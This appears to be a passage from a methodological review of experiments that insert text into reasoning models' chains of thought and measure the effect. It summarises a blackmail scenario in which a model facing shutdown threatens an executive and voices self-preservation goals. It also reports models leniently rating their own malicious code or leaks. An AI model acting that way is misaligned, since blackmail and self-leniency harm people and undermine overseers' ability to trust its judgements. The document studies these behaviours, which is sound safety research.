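These figures come from very few questions. There were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without an answer on three of them. The scoring procedure skips such cases, so the model's perfect score of 1.00 seems to rest on the other three. Experimenters should report missing answers separately, because a model that stops without answering has neither followed nor resisted the inserted reasoning.

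### Why an unchanged answer can mislead

A model may use inserted text and still give its usual answer, for example because it can reach that answer in other ways. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 600 competition mathematics problems and on smaller sets of science and logic questions. They interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at five points and made seven kinds of change. Some changes were misleading, such as a false mathematical fact or a wrong next step, and others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued its reasoning eight times from each altered trace.

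In most cases at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer, though failures were more common with early changes and smaller models. However, the researchers had chosen only problems that all nine models could already solve. This is reasonable for testing whether an interruption causes errors, but it also made the models unusually able to recover. The same false fact might have changed the answer to a harder problem.

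Inserted misleading text and noise could make a trace more than 200% longer, as the model checked what it had read or started again. C would be close to zero in these runs even though the model's behaviour had changed considerably, so it is worth recording the length of the trace along with the answer.

The final answer can also stay the same when the inserted text changes the conclusion of the trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three small DeepSeek-R1 models and one Qwen model. In one run, the mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried it forward and concluded in its trace that the answer was $20, but its final reply gave the correct answer, $18.

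On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models left the inserted mistake uncorrected in the trace but still gave a correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Without an inserted mistake, a correct answer followed a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of cases. Most of the inserted mistake's influence is therefore invisible in the final answers, and anyone judging by the traces alone would overestimate its effect on the answers.

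Phan and colleagues considered two other explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to a public test, but the same thing happened with new problems the researchers wrote. The models might also have ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. To test this, the researchers hid the question in one version and made the reply begin "Based on my thinking above" in another, and the pattern persisted in both. They conclude that the models have a hidden ability to detect and correct errors. A model might also recalculate from the figures in its trace while writing its reply, and get the sum right without detecting the earlier error. Hiding the question does not rule this out if the trace repeats the necessary figures.

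An answer may also fail to change because the model cannot use the inserted text. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted complete correct solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They placed the solution after each thought in a model's trace and let the model continue. The models often doubted the solution and wrote thousands more tokens, and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. On one problem, a model accepted the correct answer of 315 only after almost 3,000 more tokens, saying it might be right "given the time I have".

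Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, present most of the results in charts, and give no overall acceptance rate. Their insertions usually began with "Alternatively", which may have made the solution look like one more idea to try. Even so, the results show a problem with treating every unchanged answer as resistance. A model that cannot follow a proof cannot accept or reject it for good reasons. One check is to give the model the solution separately and ask whether it is correct. If the model cannot tell, its failure to use the solution is weak evidence of how it treats inserted thoughts.

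Inserted text may also have little effect simply because it does not resemble the model's own writing.

### What remains of a 73% follow rate

When the answer does change, controls can separate some of these explanations. Suppose a researcher gives the model that prefers indie games an inserted passage with an order ("I must choose blockbuster games"), several reasons and a stated answer ("So my answer is blockbuster games"), and the model chooses blockbusters in 73% of runs. All numbers in this example are invented.

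The researcher then tests shorter versions of the passage, and fills them out with neutral text so that each insertion has the same length.

| Inserted text | Runs choosing blockbusters | Difference from the full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 71 points |
| Neutral text | 11% | 62 points |
| Order | 49% | 24 points |
| Order and stated answer | 61% | 12 points |
| Order, stated answer and reasons | 73% | – |

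The neutral text matters because any interruption can disturb the reasoning, and on a question with two options a disturbance tends to make the rarer answer more common. Here, 9 of the 73 points would have come from adding text unrelated to games. Changes of style can also have an effect, as when von Recum and colleagues reworded a model's reasoning without changing its content and accuracy fell.

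The bare order accounts for another 38 points, the stated answer for 12 more, and the reasons for the remaining 12. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of this last difference is about 6.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval would just include zero. With 400 runs in each, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, and the researcher could be fairly confident that the reasons had some effect.

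The 12 points still don't measure how often the model adopts the reasons, because the order and the stated answer already produce blockbusters in 61% of runs and the reasons can only make a difference in the rest. If the researcher also inserted the reasons without an order or a stated answer, and the model chose blockbusters in 35% of runs, that would be 24 points more than with neutral text, or twice the effect that the reasons had in the full passage. This second comparison is closer to what matters for adoption, because it shows what the reasons can do without an order rather than what they add to one.

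The researcher should also replace the reasons with irrelevant ones, such as that "blockbuster" has eleven letters. If the full passage then produced blockbusters in 70% of runs, only 3 of the 12 points would depend on what the original reasons said, and the other 9 would come from giving any reason at all.

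## Resampling the reasoning around inserted text

Researchers resample a trace from a chosen sentence onward, with and without that sentence, and compare the answers. They do this because a follow rate doesn't show how inserted text affected the reasoning before the answer, and a single continuation may not be typical.

### The effect of one sentence

*Thought Anchors* set out a procedure that several later studies use. The researchers took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For a sentence S in a trace, the procedure has three steps:

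1. Have the model continue 100 times from just before S, so that it writes a new sentence T in that place, and 100 times from just after S.
2. Count the final answers in each set of continuations.
3. Drop the continuations in which T means much the same as S, and calculate how far the remaining answers differ from those with S in place.

The result is the KL divergence given earlier, which the researchers call the sentence's counterfactual importance:

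I(S) = KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

The divergence is the sum of q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a)) over all answers, where q(a) is the probability of answer a after a replacement (A′) and p(a) is its probability with S in place (A).

Suppose the model chooses indie games in 80% of continuations with S and in 50% after a different sentence. Then

I(S) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats.

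(A nat is the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms.)

The calculation is the same when a researcher has inserted S. Continuations sampled from just before the insertion show what the model would have written by itself. If S is off-policy, the filter in step 3 removes fewer continuations, since the model would seldom write anything like S.

Letting the model finish its reasoning is important. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 (110) needs only three bits. In the thirteenth sentence the model starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of correct continuations rises sharply. An experimenter who forced an answer at that point would miss the change, because the model has not yet done the conversion.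 The forced moves in the grid experiment described above have the same limitation.

Measuring influence with forced answers also made calculations look like the most influential kind of sentence. With full continuations, plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to recheck a result, appeared more influential. An inserted plan may therefore change more than an inserted calculation, although the evidence comes from only a few mathematics problems.

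All this takes a lot of compute. The average trace in the study had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence would take 14,400 runs and roughly 30 million tokens for one trace. Studies of this kind tend to use few problems and fairly small models.

### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can restate it a few lines later. The sentence's counterfactual importance then comes out low even if the idea is crucial. Macar and colleagues therefore measured how hard an idea is to remove.

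Suppose a trace contains the thought that blockbusters have better voice acting. The researcher cuts the trace before that sentence and resamples. If a sentence with a similar meaning turns up further on, the researcher cuts again at that sentence and resamples from there, and keeps going until nothing similar appears or the procedure reaches a preset limit. Resilience is the number of interventions needed before the idea stays away. (The paper's pseudocode counts the rounds that the idea survives, which is one fewer.)

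The stricter version of counterfactual importance, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

I⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Here i is the position of the original sentence, and Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of the new continuation.

They applied both measures to a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to have Alex wiped and is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

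Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any category, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes that starts near 50–50, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had more effect. The simpler measure had given all categories roughly similar scores.

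The high score for plans is less informative than it looks. Continuations in which no plan to blackmail ever appears will seldom end in blackmail, so selecting them almost guarantees a large effect. The low score for self-preservation has no such explanation. Macar and colleagues still present it as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because what a model writes may not match what happens inside it.

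Resilience needs some adaptation to be useful for studying inserted text. If the model would never have had the idea itself, cutting the reasoning before the insertion removes the idea at once, and the score is low however strongly the text affected the run. A better test would be to delete the inserted sentence, keep the reasoning that followed it up to the first restatement of the idea, resample from there, and count how often the idea returns. This would resemble the remainder R defined earlier, with the idea in place of the answer.

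### On-policy and off-policy insertions

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail and, in a related scenario, from whistleblowing. They inserted short sentences that suggested an alternative, raised consequences, expressed doubt, mentioned ethics, called for a pause or questioned the plan. They compared on-policy sentences, which were resampled at the insertion point, with off-policy sentences, which were handwritten, taken from the same model's other traces or taken from different models.

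The off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, whatever their source. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behaviour. The researchers first inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each trace, but inserting them at random positions gave a similar pattern.

A near-zero effect is not unusual in itself. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning step consequential if it changes the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For one small model working on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of its own steps met that standard, and the share was even lower with thinking on. An inserted sentence that changes nothing may therefore have the same effect as most of the model's own sentences. Macar and colleagues'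 result is interesting because of the comparison with on-policy sentences of a similar kind.

They also looked at the 128 characters before and after each insertion. In the table, "no effect" means that the model continued as before, "acknowledgment" means that it referred to the inserted sentence but kept its plan, and "plan shift" means that it substantially changed direction. The figures for mathematics come from a separate test on competition problems.

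| Scenario | Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledgment | Plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail | Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Blackmail | Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Another model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
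| Whistleblowing | Same model, another run | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled in place | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Another model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Mathematics | Same model, another run | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
| Mathematics | Resampled in place | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the share of plan shifts is nearly the same for every source. The main difference is that the model acknowledged resampled sentences about twice as often as the others. The table therefore doesn't explain why resampled sentences had a so much larger effect on the final outcome.

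Part of the reason may be that a plan can shift in any direction. In one published example, the researchers inserted a sentence they had written themselves, "But wait, is this really the right approach?", after the model had noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The model then considered telling others about Kyle's behaviour so that they would remove him. This counts as a plan shift, but not the kind the sentence was meant to produce.

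The mathematics results do not fit the pattern. The resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. But the resampled sentences scored highest on a separate scale of effect size from 0 to 5 (3.84, against 3.49 for handwritten ones). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than changes of strategy do. If so, off-policy text isn't weak in general, and a result from one kind of task may not apply to another.

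Any difference in effect between on-policy and off-policy sentences must come from their wording and content, since nothing in the trace marks who wrote a sentence. The results therefore don't show that a model recognises and favours its own words. The sentences did differ in content. In one trace, the model had speculated that Kyle's girlfriend might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." In another example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" came after a fact that the model had just read in an email. Both sentences express doubt, but only the resampled one is a sensible objection to what came before.

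Macar and colleagues also had an agent with access to the model's token probabilities write sentences, but these still had weaker effects than resampled ones. Making the wording more probable was apparently not enough to make a sentence fit.

Another limitation of on-policy insertion is that resampling can supply a doubt only where the model sometimes produces that doubt already. If a model chooses blockbusters in just 2 of 100 ordinary runs, on-policy arguments for them will be rare, and those that appear will be the ones it produces most easily. An experiment that relies on them shows much less about whether the model would adopt an idea foreign to it than about how it responds to reasoning it was already likely to produce.

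### Reasoning from a hint the model never saw

The transplant test described earlier comes closer to that situation, because the model receives reasoning written under a hint but not the hint itself. Macar and colleagues ran the test on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using hints that favoured a wrong answer. They compared 100 runs with the hint and 100 without it for each multiple-choice question, found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points, and transplanted one reasoning trace from each.

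The model can reject the transplanted reasoning, since it can recheck a weak step and nothing in the question now favours the wrong answer. The gradual rise in hinted answers reported above therefore suggests that plausible reasoning can influence a model without an order. With the later portions, however, the model may have copied the answer, which the end of a trace usually states. The increase over the early and middle portions is better evidence that the model was using the content.

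Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that a hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Some of the bias is therefore in what the traces leave out, so someone checking each sentence for mistakes might find nothing wrong.

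These 40 questions are not typical, because hints of this sort usually don't change the answer. A transplant also measures only the influence that passes through the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through reasoning that never mentions it.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant test with the same model on medical questions. Some of their hints gave false clinical evidence for a wrong option, while others only asserted that the option was correct. For each type of hint, they took 20 traces that never mentioned the hint, cut them every four sentences, and generated 30 answers from each cut.

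In the median trace, the hinted answer reached a probability of 50% about 35% of the way through with false evidence, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. This fits the distinction between using text as a premise and obeying or copying it. A model can reason from a false clinical finding early on, but it can use a bare assertion only when it has to choose an answer.

But ordinary traces may also settle on an answer only near the end, and Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matching traces written without a hint. A researcher could collect some by running the model without the hint until it chooses the same wrong option. They also selected questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 20 points, but they estimated this from only ten runs per condition, where a difference that large can easily arise by chance.

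Influence is sometimes concentrated in a few sentences of the trace. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) measures the importance of each sentence in reasoning where a model gives in to the user. In 87% of these traces, at least one sentence exceeded a high threshold for importance, compared with 13% of correct traces. Such sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through, and the word "user" appeared in them ten times as often as in the important sentences of correct traces. Macar and colleagues excluded traces that mentioned the hint, so they may have removed the cases in which a single sentence has most of the influence.

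### When the continuations agree

Even if 97 of 100 continuations from an inserted argument end in "blockbuster games", the model may not have adopted the argument. The inserted text may leave it little else to write. If that text ends with "So my answer is blockbuster games", the model will almost certainly give the same answer, regardless of how it assessed the reasons.

A model's final answer can also agree with a piece of text because the model had already decided before the text appeared. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against an interview 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. A less conclusive remark, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", raised the rate of yes decisions by 7.5 percentage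 points for one résumé, apparently by reminding the model that it was only granting an interview, not a job.

The outcome may even be largely settled before the trace begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open-weight models harmful and harmless requests. They cut each trace after a fifth of its length, generated eight final responses from that point, and measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. If each response had an even chance of being a refusal, the average would be 0.875. All four models averaged below 0.2, which is roughly what 95% agreement would give.

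The opening fifth of the reasoning may not be responsible for this, because a probe on the first token of the trace could already tell most eventual refusals from compliant answers. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly in 84% to 95% of cases. An experimenter who inserted that opening and saw consistent refusals could easily mistake the effect of the request for the effect of the inserted text. Runs without the insertion are therefore as necessary here as they are for C.

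Still, the traces often seemed to change direction. Ri and colleagues looked at passages that turned from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse, and generated 100 responses from before each turn and 100 from after it. Most turns had no significant effect. About 74% of them came when at least 95% of responses already went the same way.

Du and colleagues found that a strong cue can have a similar effect on the measurements. They asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 everyday disputes, with and without a cue in the question that favoured one verdict. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model gave the verdict the cue favoured 95% of the time. Once the verdict was nearly certain, no later sentence could change it much, even one that mentioned the cue. An inserted passage that settles the answer would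 likewise make the reasoning after it look unimportant.

A low score, like an unchanged answer, doesn't show that the model didn't use a sentence. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it can solve from any point. A line that works out part of the expression may be a necessary step, but including it doesn't improve the model's chances of getting the right result if the model would have got there anyway.

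They also object to using the KL divergence, partly because it has no sign. In the worked example, the score would still be 0.22 if S had made blockbusters the 80% answer. The divergence also rises when a sentence only moves runs from one irrelevant answer to another. They propose a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage, the probability of a chosen answer just after a sentence minus its probability just before. For inserted text, this is C measured at the insertion point. Advantage is easier to interpret, but it has no filter for paraphrases, so a sentence that the model nearly always writes in some form has an advantage close to zero.

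The filter also has problems. *Thought Anchors* converts sentences into lists of numbers and counts two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8. The researchers chose 0.8 because it was the median for their pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half the pairs count as different regardless of what they mean. These scores can also be high for sentences that share most of their words but contradict each other, such as "I should pick blockbusters" and "I shouldn't pick blockbusters". Few replacements pass the filter when the context strongly constrains the next sentence, and the researchers warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. For an inserted argument, it would be sensible to have a person check a sample of both the accepted and rejected replacements.

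Better evidence of adoption would come from the later reasoning than from the answer. *Thought Anchors* includes a measure of how much a sentence S raises the chance that a later sentence F appears:

I(S → F) = P(F appears | S) − P(F appears | T ≉ S)

In a problem about page numbers, for instance, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. A researcher could insert an argument about voice acting in blockbuster games and count how often the model later infers that such games suit people who play for the story. An increase would suggest that the model used the argument as a premise, even if it still chose indie games.

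Reading the trace is a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. Du and colleagues describe two sentences from one trace on a geometry problem, both of which consider whether the model has made a mistake. The sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer. The one suggesting an error in a point's coordinates raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

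## The same words attributed to different speakers

Resampling shows how much an inserted sentence changes the reasoning after it, but not whether it does so because it is in the model's own turn. To test this, researchers keep the words the same and change who appears to have said them. They can move a sentence from the reasoning trace to the model's earlier reply, the user's message or the system prompt. They can also present it as another model's work, but chat formats usually have no role for a second model, so its words have to be quoted in someone else's message.

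If an argument for blockbuster games works equally well from every position, the model is using it as information or obeying it as an instruction. If it works better in the model's own turn, the speaker difference D is positive. But D can also be near zero because two effects cancel out, since a model tends to continue its own turn consistently and also tends to do what users ask.

### Whose decision it was

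In the Lincoln example, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put the same hint in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. The hint was an angry first-person insistence that Lincoln must be left out because he was human, and it included the sentence "This is not the user's request, but my own decision." Lincoln was missing from the list wherever the hint was placed.

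The difference was in whose decision the model said it was. When the hint was in the user's message, the model even told the user afterwards, "you explicitly instructed me to avoid mentioning him," which was the opposite of what was written in the hint. The most informative result of the case study is that, in this case, the role tag influenced the model's attribution more than the hint's own description of its origin.

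When the hint was in its trace, the model wrote "This is my own decision." That phrase, like the model's use of "I", comes from the hint, so it is weak evidence of internalisation.

When the hint was in the system prompt, the model attributed it to "the assistant's think section". The hint came directly after a sentence telling the model that its think section was private, so the model may have read the hint as the contents of that section rather than as an ordinary system instruction.

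In a second appendix, Hao and colleagues describe two conversations about Einstein with a similar hint in the trace. In one, the model wrote that it felt "satisfied with this rebellion". Neither satisfaction nor rebellion was in the hint, so the model wasn't just repeating it. They conclude that the model had adopted the reasoning as part of its identity within the conversation. But a model that was only continuing a villain's monologue would invent the same sort of detail. Hao and colleagues also say the pattern holds across all the model families they tested, but their case study covers only DeepSeek-R1 and includes no counts.

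A better hint would leave out whose decision it was ("Lincoln should not be on the list"). The researcher could then count how often the model calls the decision its own with the hint in each position. A more revealing test would insert "this is the user's request" into the trace when the user made no such request. If the model still wrote that it had decided to leave Lincoln out, it could not have copied that from the hint.

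### Errors that models correct only for other people

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors in either the model's own turn or the user's message. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3." The model ends its turn without comment. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model explains that the answer is 2.

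Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school word problems into which another model had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. The table shows the average rate at which 14 open-weight, non-reasoning models reached the correct answer. In the last column, the error is in the model's turn and Tsui added "Wait" after it.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
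|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "self-correction blind spot",

B = 1 − A(model's turn) / A(user's message),

where A is the share of correct answers. B is 0 when position makes no difference and 1 when the model never recovers from the error in its own turn. It averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Because B is a ratio, it can be large when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B was correct 18.1% of the time with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with it in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 89% from a difference of 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on the trivial questions, 57%, but there the difference was 57 points.

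The models can evidently do the arithmetic, since they correct most of the same errors when a user makes them. This doesn't show that they trust their own turn, because they must respond to a user's message but can simply stop when the answer is already in their own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the turn, and so limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship.

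Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the word leaves the error in the model's turn and doesn't indicate who made it. A model that had committed to the wrong answer should not abandon it so easily. More likely, the model tended not to recheck what was already in its turn. Tsui found that in most ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

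Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. The clearest case is Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets of questions, it recovered from errors in its own turn 11.7% of the time without reasoning, 84.3% with reasoning, and 86.8% without reasoning but with "Wait". The parameters were the same throughout, so the position of the words can't have a fixed effect on this model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did slightly better on the word problems when the error was in its own turn (91.6% correct) than when it was in the user's message (88.9%). An 8-billion-parameter version did much worse on the trivial questions when the error was in its own turn (46.2% against 90.6%), perhaps because it seldom rechecks its answers to such questions.

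Tsui had inserted all of these errors. When the models had made the errors themselves and left them uncorrected, presenting them in a user's message led to a correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch, because they may not have known how to correct the rest. Some of these corrections might also have happened on any second attempt, whoever the error was attributed to.

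*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) disagrees with Tsui about the cause. It argues that the role carrying the error matters most and that "Wait" is incidental. It says a model can revise the content of its trace but doesn't treat the trace as a separate object it can comment on. Tsui's figures make it hard to dismiss "Wait", which has a large effect without any change of role. Still, the distinction between revising and commenting is useful for scoring these experiments. The models that Phan and colleagues tested seldom corrected an inserted mistake openly but often gave the right answer anyway, so a researcher who counted only open objections could find a large difference between speakers where the final answers differ very little.

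### Judging a finished turn

Researchers can keep a model from passing over the words without comment by ending the turn that contains them and then asking the model to judge them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model rated an action, such as a code change, either as part of its own earlier turn or as something the user presented in a new conversation. In some runs the model had produced the action itself, and in others the researchers had inserted another model's or a person's work into its turn.

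The models were more lenient towards actions in their own turn, especially bad ones. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when the user presented it, and 0 when it was in the model's own turn. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving reasoning models more room to think did not consistently reduce the bias.

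The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself and was weak or absent when someone else had. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own work. But a model's own mistakes are probably also the hardest for it to judge. If its safety rating for a piece of code is uncertain, a change of format can change the rating, whereas it may rate another model's obvious mistake as unsafe in either format. Researchers could separate these explanations by matching the two groups of actions on how uncertain the model's rating is when the user presents them.

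This suggests that placing inserted text in the model's turn does little by itself to make the model trust it, since the researcher has usually written the text or taken it from elsewhere. The errors in Tsui's study also came from elsewhere, yet the gap there was large. The results may differ mainly because Tsui's models could stop without giving a judgement, while those in the later study had to give one.

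*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's own answer affects its confidence. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In the next turn it received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and could change its answer. The researchers sometimes left its first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx". They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

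The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When given contrary advice, it switched 39.2% of the time with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see, though the researchers tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition.

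Another possible explanation is that the model simply copied the answer it could see. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was not copying blindly. However, it could easily check which number was even. On the latitude questions, it was often unsure and may still have relied on the visible answer because it had no better way to decide.

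When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is the best evidence here that attribution itself matters, because both models' answers should be about equally reliable. However, Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something did not by itself make it more lenient. These results are compatible if a statement about authorship can cancel a bias created by the conversation but cannot create one itself. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

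A model's preference for its own answer can also be reasonable. If a reasoning model can see its earlier conclusion but no longer the reasoning behind it, the conclusion is evidence of what that reasoning found, and the model can use it instead of repeating the work. This did not apply to Gemma on the latitude questions, because its first reply contained only the letter of its choice, with no reasoning.

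### A cleaner comparison

Moving a sentence from one speaker to another can change its meaning. In the model's trace, "I must choose blockbuster games" is a decision by the model, but in the user's message it describes the user's own choice. Rewriting it as "you must" would keep it as an instruction to the model but change the words. An impersonal argument, such as "blockbuster games have better voice acting", avoids the problem because it means the same thing from any speaker.

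Developers generally train models to follow users and system prompts, so moving an instruction from the reasoning trace to a user message or system prompt may also give it more authority. But *The Self-Correction Illusion* reports that what the surrounding text says about whether to trust an instruction matters more than the role tag, and that a user's message can override the usual priority of the system prompt. The wording around the inserted text should therefore be the same in every position.

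Training data also treats the two positions differently, in that a mistake in a user's message is often followed by a correction, while the model's own turns are mostly polished answers. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Researchers can't remove a model's training history, but they can compare models trained with and without such traces.

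The remaining differences are easier to control. Words in the trace are usually closer to the answer than words in the user's message, so the researcher can add neutral text to equalise the distance. In every condition the model should also continue from the same last words, for instance "Now I need to choose", so that it has the same opportunity to object. Finally, as with follow rates, the neutral text needs its own runs, here in each position. Let r be the argument and n a neutral passage of the same length. The corrected speaker difference is then

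D′ = [P(a | x, r in the trace) − P(a | x, n in the trace)] − [P(a | x, r from the user) − P(a | x, n from the user)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model chooses blockbusters in 52% of runs when the argument is in its trace and 30% when it is in the user's message. With the neutral passage, the rates are 11% and 3%. The simple difference D is 22 points, but D′ is (52 − 11) − (30 − 3) = 14 points. The other 8 points also appear with the neutral passage, so they aren't due to the argument.

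To find out what produces the other 14, the researcher could use both arguments the model had written and arguments it hadn't, adding a sentence that names the author correctly in half the runs and incorrectly in the rest. If D′ changed with the stated author, the model would be responding to the stated authorship. If D′ were large only for arguments the model had written, familiar wording or content would be a better explanation. If D′ stayed the same in all these conditions, that would suggest the effect comes from the position of the words alone. The researcher could then have the user raise the same objection in every condition and count how often the model defends the argument, since a model can follow words in its own turn without being more likely to defend them.

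## Later mentions and explanations of inserted text

Researchers also look for signs of inserted text later in the trace and in the model's reply when someone asks why it gave its answer. Studies often report a single "faithfulness" or "acknowledgment" rate, but that rate can combine three behaviors. In the example of the inserted argument about voice acting in blockbuster games, a model that later writes "the voice acting is better" has repeated the argument. If it draws an inference it would not have drawn without the argument, it has used the argument. If the user asks why it chose blockbusters and it replies "because of the voice acting", it has cited the argument as a reason.

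### How researchers score each one

The simplest way to measure repetition is to search for key phrases. The search has to start after the insertion, because the inserted words are already in the trace. This method misses paraphrases and can count shared vocabulary as repetition. Linzmayer and Elhadad had the second problem with their medical hints, since correct reasoning about a disease uses many of the same words as a false claim about it. They used GPT-4.1 as a judge instead. It counted false evidence as unmentioned if no sentence stated or paraphrased the claim, and a bare assertion as unmentioned if no sentence referred to it.

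Linzmayer and Elhadad judged the trace and the visible answer separately, and found mentions of the hint far more often in the trace. A repetition rate therefore depends on which of the two the researcher reads. They also point out that the model may have adopted the hinted answer even when the text doesn't mention the hint.

Testing whether a model uses an inserted sentence requires an experiment, such as resampling with and without the sentence to see whether a later step changes. To test whether the model cites the sentence, the researcher asks the model for its reasons, and a judge compares the reply with the inserted text.

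### What a judge model can get wrong

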